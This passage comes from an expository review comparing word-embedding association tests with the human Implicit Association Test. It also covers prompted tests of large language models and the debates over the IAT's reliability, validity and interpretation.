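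Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken all associations, because in earlier work step-by-step reasoning made models worse at learning artificial grammars, which people also learn better without putting their reasoning into words. The results instead fit an account in which reasoning gives more influence to the social values that developers trained into the model. The study does not show how that happens, and Apsel and Jones suggest reading the models' intermediate text to find out.

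The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before answering is the closest equivalent to a reaction time. An experimenter could give the model the two combined tasks of the IAT on flowers and insects and count the tokens before each answer. If the awkward pairing took an average of 520 tokens and the easy one 460, with a standard deviation of 150, the equivalent of the D score would be 0.40. A higher count for a racial pairing would be ambiguous, because the extra tokens might be remarks about whether the pairing is offensive. The flower and insect test can serve as a control. Difficulty is the more likely cause if its awkward pairing also lengthens the text, and safety training is more likely if only the social pairings do.

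All of the models in these studies came out before 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Apsel and Jones found large differences between model families, so a newer model may not behave like its predecessor.

### Recognising the test

Comparing the vectors for *rose* and *wasp* doesn't change them, but a prompted model processes the whole task at once, so the test itself can affect its answers. The word lists come from IATs that psychologists have published and discussed online for more than 25 years, so the model's training text very probably includes the lists, the results and the arguments about them.

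This could move the score in either direction. A model might produce a balanced list, which would fit GPT-4's identical zeros for surnames. Or it might complete the pattern that the research papers describe, and so agree with people because it had learned what psychologists report about them. That agreement would be weak evidence about whether ordinary language carries the association. Training text also includes sentences that state a stereotype in order to criticise it, and a large model can draw on these in ways that word2vec could not.

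Bai and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and had a language model generate new word lists. The preprint reports 17 stereotypes in the expected direction with the reworded prompts, so the results do not depend on one phrasing. New lists only partly prevent a model from recognising the test, because any prompt that offers two names and a mixture of wedding and office words makes its purpose obvious. The experiment with *cause* and *restore* is much harder to recognise, though psychologists had published that one too.

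### Forced choices and strong scores

The sorting task requires the model to put a name after every word, and the list suggests only one neat way to divide the words. If a model gives *Ben* a probability of 55 per cent after each career word and *Julia* 55 per cent after each family word, picking names at random according to those probabilities gives an expected score of 0.55 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. Always picking the likelier name gives a score of 1. The same slight preference can therefore produce a score near zero or the maximum, depending on the setting that controls how names are picked.

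The answers within a list also depend on one another, because a model writes the list from top to bottom and each name affects those that follow. After *home – Julia* and *office – Ben*, the model may just continue the pattern. The fourteen words then provide far fewer than fourteen independent observations, just as the 25 flowers in a WEAT provided far fewer than 25.

GPT-4's score of 0.998 does not show that it associates *black* with unpleasantness more strongly than people do. Bai and colleagues contrast the extremity of the score with human results, but elsewhere in the same paper they rightly warn against comparing the scores directly with the IAT. For open models, a researcher can avoid the problem by presenting one word at a time and recording the probability the model assigns to each name.

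### Safety training and the gap between prompts and vectors

Most of the evidence above comes from models trained in two stages, first to predict text and then to give answers that human raters prefer. The refusals, the favourable result for gay people and the effect of reasoning all suggest that the second stage affects the score. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the sorting task in several languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues in which methods that removed explicit bias sometimes left implicit associations in place.

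When a model goes through a second stage of training after learning from text, it is harder to tell which associations it absorbed from language. A stereotype that remains after the second stage probably came from the text, although Bai and colleagues raise the possibility that training on human preferences between pairs of answers amplifies biases in relative choices. A missing stereotype is uninformative, because developers may have removed one that the model learned from the text. The better experiment is to give the same test to a model before and after the second stage, which is possible when a company publishes both versions.

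A prompted score also cannot replace a WEAT on the same model. Because GPT-4's own vectors are not public, Bai's group compared its answers with WEAT scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models. The two correlated at 0.36 over single prompts and at 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. If each of the 21 stereotypes counts as one data point, the confidence interval for the second figure is about 0.42 to 0.88. The measures therefore broadly agree on which stereotypes are strong, but they agree poorly on individual prompts. With Llama 3, whose vectors are open, they again agreed only after averaging, and they agreed most closely in the model's middle layers.

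## What agreement between vectors and people can establish

Agreement between a WEAT and an IAT is informative only to the extent that both tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are said to measure. Psychologists have argued about the IAT's validity for more than twenty years, and any conclusion from a matching WEAT score depends on how that argument turns out.

### How stable an IAT score is

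Some psychologists use "implicit" to mean automatic or unconscious mental processes. Greenwald and colleagues recommend using it only for methods of inferring an attitude without asking about it. Under that definition a WEAT is also an implicit measure, and its agreement with the IAT need not involve the unconscious.

Across 58 studies, the average correlation between people's first and second scores was 0.50. Another 257 studies measured agreement between the parts of a single session, which averaged 0.80. So about 80 per cent of the variation in scores from one session is systematic, but only 50 per cent lasts until the next session. The 30 per cent that is systematic but does not last reflects something real about the person that day, such as mood or recent experience, or something about the setting.

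Averaging a person's scores over repeated tests makes the result more reliable. The formula for averaging training runs also applies to people. If a single session has a reliability of 0.50, the average of eight sessions has a reliability of 8 × 0.50 / (1 + 7 × 0.50), or 0.89. Greenwald and colleagues report the same figure for people who took eight IATs over two years.

Group averages are much steadier than individual scores. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes a study in which people took a race IAT twice, two months apart. Their scores correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.88 for their self-reported racial preferences, yet the group's average hardly changed. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, used data from 2,036 people to separate the associations behind race IAT scores from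 the effort to answer accurately. The accuracy component was fairly stable between occasions, but the associations, which researchers want to compare with text, were not.

### Predicting what people do

If IAT scores reflect associations that matter, they should predict behaviour. Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have estimated how well the scores do this.

In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological responses. Self-reported attitudes predicted these outcomes better on average (0.361), but their correlations varied much more, and they predicted less well on socially sensitive topics. For race, the IAT correlation was 0.236. Critics led by Frederick Oswald obtained a correlation of 0.148 in 2013. They concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate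 against whom" (quoted in Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, 2019).

Greenwald and two co-authors (2015) attributed most of the gap to which correlations each side counted. The 2009 analysis included only correlations that its authors expected to be positive, whereas the critics also included many for which theory predicted no relationship. Both policies are defensible, since the first estimates how well the IAT predicts where it should and the second is closer to how well it predicts in general. The critics replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that IAT scores are poor predictors of discrimination under every method of counting.

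*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of these meta-analyses and covered 36,071 people. IAT scores and self-reports each predicted behaviour beyond what the other predicted, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11, and the correlations varied widely between studies. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* later tested the IAT against 250 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.079.

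| Estimate | Correlation with the IAT | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009, all topics | 0.274 | 7.5% |
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009, race | 0.236 | 5.6% |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | 0.148 | 2.2% |
| Estimate for 2019, as given by Replication Index | 0.097 | 0.9% |
| *A Comparative Investigation*, 250 outcomes | 0.079 | 0.6% |

Unreliable scores lower these correlations, but not by enough to explain why they are so small. With a reliability of 0.50, correcting for noise means dividing by √0.50, which raises 0.148 to 0.21 and 0.097 to 0.14. The correction would be larger if behaviour was also measured poorly, and the review *Systemic racism* notes that this is a weakness of many of these studies.

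Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, goes further than the other critics. His statistical models gave no evidence that IATs measure anything distinct from self-reports, and he found no support for the claim that they add useful predictions. By contrast, *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports a coefficient of 0.12 for IATs after controlling for self-reports, which is small but clearly above zero.

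This dispute matters less for comparisons with word vectors, because those studies use average IAT scores, which are much less noisy than individual ones. But averaging does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. If Schimmack is right, a match between text and the IAT shows that text resembles people's attitudes in general, not specifically implicit ones.

### People or places

In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed instead that an IAT score mostly reflects how easily an idea comes to mind, which depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the person. Surroundings change little from month to month, so average scores are stable even though individuals' scores fluctuate. This would also explain why young children score like adults, since they live in the same places.

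In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) rely mainly on a reanalysis of an experiment on 18 college campuses that tested nine ways to reduce implicit racial bias. They report that students' scores at the first and second tests correlated at only 0.25, while campus averages correlated at 0.72. When they reassigned students to campuses at random, the correlation between campus averages fell to about 0.25, so averaging alone doesn't create the stability and there must be real differences between campuses. In other work, they found that counties where enslaved people made up more of the population in 1860 have higher implicit bias today.

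Connor and Evers (2020) replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that the same results would follow if implicit bias were a trait of individuals, measured with a lot of error. The arithmetic supports them. If differences between places account for only 2 per cent of the variation in single scores, the formula used for repeated sessions gives a place's average a reliability of 0.67 for 100 people and 0.95 for 1,000. The formula gives the same result whether a place scores high because of its monuments and street life or because more biased people live there.

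Connor and Evers illustrated the point with Project Implicit data, in which average bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays. The averages for the days of the week were almost perfectly stable (r = 0.95), but the day explained only 0.01 per cent of the variation in individual scores, while a person's previous score explained 6 per cent. They thought it absurd to conclude that implicit bias is a property of days of the week. Payne and colleagues answered that the pattern would matter a great deal if discrimination also peaked on Sundays. They had never claimed, they added, that places vary more than people, only that differences between places are more reliable and more predictive.

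The two sides now agree on most of the facts. Greenwald and colleagues side with Connor and Evers, and note that people's retest scores match their first scores about as closely after long intervals as within two days. This is hard to explain if the scores reflect passing moods, but not if they reflect surroundings, because most people remain in the same surroundings.

If the situational view is right, comparing IAT averages with pooled text makes more sense. A WEAT score describes a corpus rather than individuals, and an IAT average would describe a social environment that includes what people write. Durrheim and colleagues make a similar case when they present embeddings as a way to measure the bias of a language community directly, without testing its members one by one. But on the situational view, agreement between the two measures could also reveal little about any person's associations,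 because both would describe the same environment.

On the individual view, the comparison is still possible because the IAT average describes a typical member of the population, whom text might also resemble. On either view, matching the text to the people tested is hard. The Common Crawl is not a sample of the language that students in Seattle encountered in 1998. Comparisons between places avoid this mismatch, but word frequency can distort them.

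### What a WEAT score mixes together

A corpus weights people by how much they write, whereas an IAT average counts each person once. If 990 people write 1,000 words each and ten people write 100,000 words each, the ten prolific writers make up one per cent of the population but supply about half of the text. A WEAT score also cannot distinguish a community that agrees from one that is split. If half the writers praise a group and half condemn it, the group's vector lands somewhere in the middle, a position few of the writers hold.

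People also often mention the exception and leave out what they expect, so something that everyone takes for granted may leave hardly any trace in text. Writers say *male nurse* because they expect a nurse to be a woman, and they seldom write *female nurse*. The pronouns nearby still reflect that expectation, but phrases like *male nurse* put *male* next to *nurse*, which weakens the association between nurses and women in the vectors.

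Another mixture concerns openly stated opinions and incidental usage. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, argue that a WEAT measures explicit and implicit bias together, and so measures neither properly. Greenwald is one of the IAT's inventors, which gives the objection some weight. They sorted sentences from the English and Chinese Wikipedias, Twitter and the Chinese site Weibo as follows:

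- A sentence that names a category and contains a pleasant or unpleasant word, such as one calling flowers beautiful, counts as explicit.
- A sentence that names a member of the category instead, such as one calling a rose beautiful, counts as implicit.

They then scored the sentiment of each sentence with standard software, which can account for negation. In the English Wikipedia, explicit sentences favoured African Americans over European Americans, while implicit sentences favoured European Americans. The two kinds of sentence differed less for flowers and insects, as psychologists would expect, since people have no reason to hide their feelings about them.

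Finally, Wang and colleagues removed the explicit sentences from each corpus and ran the WEAT on the rest. In most cases the score changed significantly, and it changed more for social groups than for flowers or weapons. For race in the English Wikipedia, the explicit sentences numbered about 98,000 out of 99 million, or 0.1 per cent. It is plausible that such a small removal had an effect, because Brunet and colleagues reversed an association by deleting 0.07 per cent of a newspaper's articles. But Wang and colleagues report no control that removed the same number of random sentences, so some of the change could come from retraining.

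Their division between explicit and implicit bias is also debatable. Writing that a rose is beautiful states an opinion as openly as writing that flowers are beautiful. The IAT uses roses to stand for flowers because participants need items to sort, and it is indirect because it measures response times, which a sentence doesn't have. The WEAT scores on the remaining text also did not always match the sentiment scores for implicit bias.

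The paper's other new finding is that implicit bias varies less from month to month than explicit bias, but this may be an effect of sample size. Most topics had more implicit sentences than explicit ones, often several times more, which makes the monthly averages for implicit bias steadier. The exception to the finding was China and America, where explicit sentences outnumbered implicit ones on both social media sites.

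So the objection to the WEAT is sound, but this experiment doesn't measure how much of a WEAT score comes from open statements of opinion. If a few such statements supply much of the score, its agreement with the IAT partly reflects opinions that people stated openly.

### When the score does not predict what a system does

Engineers often use the WEAT for a different purpose, to estimate whether a program built on word vectors will treat people unequally. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether it can do this. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and raised or lowered the bias in them, either by removing selected sentences (up to five per cent of the text) before training or by moving pairs such as *she* and *housekeeper* closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. For each version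 they computed a WEAT, trained a program on the vectors and measured the gap in the program's performance between groups.

Some of the programs identified which person a pronoun refers to, such as whether *she* can refer to a farmer in a sentence that also mentions a nurse. Others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. The researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of a program's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

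| Task | Relationship between WEAT and performance gap |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall |
| Pronouns, fastText | None |
| Hate speech, English | None overall; for recall, positive after adjusting the vectors and negative after removing sentences |
| Hate speech, Spanish, against women | No positive correlation |
| Hate speech, Spanish, against migrants | Positive in one narrow condition, negative or absent elsewhere |

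The programs could also differ in ways that the WEAT did not track. Before any adjustment, the English hate-speech detector built on fastText had ten points more precision on tweets aimed at men than on tweets aimed at women, while the one built on word2vec had four points less precision on tweets aimed at men.

A WEAT score is therefore a bad gauge of how fair a program is, but the vectors may still contain the associations. A hate-speech detector learns from labelled tweets which words signal abuse, and whether *she* lies near *family* may have little to do with that. The correlation did appear in word2vec when the association bore directly on the task, as it does when a program has to accept that a farmer can be female. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider the WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts.

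The result counts against the stronger claim that a system which has absorbed an association will act on it. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in people when they combined studies that tried to change implicit measures. The changes did not carry over into behaviour. This does not establish another likeness between vectors and people, since a test that measures the wrong thing would also fail to predict behaviour in both.

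Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied only static vectors. They argue that more complicated models are unlikely to behave better, but a large language model uses the same associations for every task. The link that Bai and colleagues found between biased sorting and biased decisions does not settle the matter, because both came from a single prompt.

### Three readings of the agreement

If a WEAT and an IAT agree on some topic, the agreement has at least three possible interpretations, and each implies different results on further tests.

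| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The vectors are a record of culture in text | Scores follow the corpus from one decade, place or genre to another. Simple counts do about as well as vectors. Associations that people have but seldom write about are missing. |
| The vectors share an associative structure with human memory | Vectors match people better than counts do, above all for words that rarely appear together. Strong and weak associations fall in the same order in both, also on topics that nobody chose in advance. |
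| The agreement is an artefact of word choice and frequency | Other word lists weaken or reverse the result. So does matching the lists for frequency. Some of the effect appears even in shuffled text. |

The claim that word vectors record culture has the most direct evidence, because deleting articles or swapping men and women in the text changed the scores, and counts matched the labour market as well as vectors did. This doesn't show how people store associations, since a good encyclopaedia also records that nurses are mostly women.

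Shared structure is the more interesting possibility, and the claim that models absorb human associations usually implies something like it. The best evidence for it so far is that vectors reproduced people's free associations much better than raw counts did. The 95 IAT topics would allow a stronger test. Researchers would predict the average scores from counts and from vectors trained on the same text, then compare the results on topics whose words seldom occur next to pleasant or unpleasant ones. If the vectors predicted the scores better on those topics, the links they derive from shared contexts would resemble links that people make. The corpus would have to be very large, because vectors also smooth out noise, which gives them an advantage over sparse counts that has nothing to do with memory.

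The artefact reading is hard to defend for the test on flowers and insects, which gave a positive result with nearly every corpus and method, and much easier to defend for the tests on names. Durrheim and colleagues cite studies that retrained vectors on 20 or more subsamples of a corpus and got almost the same scores each time. This consistency does not rule out an artefact, because the subsamples all share the corpus's word frequencies and the researcher's word list and would reproduce an artefact just as precisely.

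### Associations that people lack

Even a test that always found an association would agree with people whenever they have one. The *Science* paper included no pair of categories on which people are neutral, so its results don't show how often the test finds associations that people don't have.

Suppose researchers ran a WEAT on 100 pairs of categories for which people show an association and 100 for which they do not, and it detected 90 of the associations. If it also gave a positive result for 10 of the other pairs, 90 per cent of its positive results would be right. If it gave a positive result for 60 of them, only 60 per cent would be right. The eight IATs in the *Science* paper cannot distinguish these two cases, because eight successes in a row on known associations are equally likely in both (0.9⁸, or about 0.43).

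The few hints about that rate are mixed. Workers did not recognise about half of the associations that Swinger and colleagues' algorithm found in GloVe, but the long lists of male and female names gave a null result for emotion words.

The IAT can also suggest associations that people don't have. Greenwald and colleagues warn that people are slow to sort items from a category they don't know, which makes the category look disliked. Rare words pose a similar problem in text, because their scores may reflect their rarity. If one group's names are unfamiliar to the people taking the IAT and also rare in the corpus, both tests could produce the same wrong result for related reasons, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Greenwald and colleagues add that the items themselves can be unfamiliar if people can sort them easily, which protects a well-designed IAT, but a WEAT has no similar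 protection.

Psychologists have also disputed where "no preference" lies on the IAT's scale. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued that it lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so the usual scoring would find a preference for White people in too many test-takers. Dario Cvencek and colleagues responded with a meta-analysis of 36 studies that each used three IATs. A theory of how the three scores should relate predicts a straight line through the origin if zero means no preference, and the observed line had an intercept of −0.005. Word vectors have no comparable check on their zero point.

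Researchers could use Project Implicit's data to measure the WEAT's false positive rate directly. Many of its topics have enough sessions to pick out pairs of things whose average score is very close to zero, and researchers could run a WEAT on those pairs. They would have to exclude topics like rival sports teams, where the average is near zero because two groups of people feel strongly in opposite directions.

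### One scale or many concepts

Four of the eight IATs in the *Science* paper, and all 95 of those that Bhatia and Walasek analysed, concern liking one thing more than another. To agree with people on such tests, a system needs only one number for each word, its pleasantness. A printed list of pleasantness ratings would pass the test on flowers and insects without containing anything about petals, stings or gardens. Bhatia and Walasek's best model in effect extracted such a list from the vectors, which shows that the vectors encode pleasantness. This is a real finding about text, but a shared ranking on one scale is weak evidence of shared concepts.

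*Wasp* and *funeral* fall close together on a pleasantness scale, but someone asked to group words would more likely put *wasp* with *rose*, since both belong in a garden. Twenty words have 20 positions on a scale but form 190 pairs, so matching people's judgements of how closely every pair is related is a much more demanding test of the vectors than matching pleasantness ratings. Researchers could also remove the part of each similarity that pleasantness explains and check whether the remainder still matches people's judgements.

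Tests on stereotypes have to measure more than pleasantness, because *career* and *family*, for example, are both pleasant. Pleasantness can still affect the results, as it may have done when groups that scored high on warmth also scored high on competence. For this reason, Greenwald and colleagues advise designers of stereotype IATs to contrast equally pleasant qualities, and the same advice would improve a WEAT.

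The best example of agreement beyond pleasantness comes from a study by Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans, which Durrheim and colleagues summarise. In the Google News vectors, opera and jazz lay towards the rich end of a scale from rich to poor, and bluegrass and rap towards the poor end. On a scale from White to Black, opera and bluegrass lay towards one end, and jazz and rap towards the other. Each genre has a different combination of class and race, so no single scale could produce the pattern. The researchers also asked online workers to rate 54 words, such as *boxing*, *nanny* and *salad*, on gender, race and class. The ratings correlated with the vectors at 0.88 for gender, 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class.
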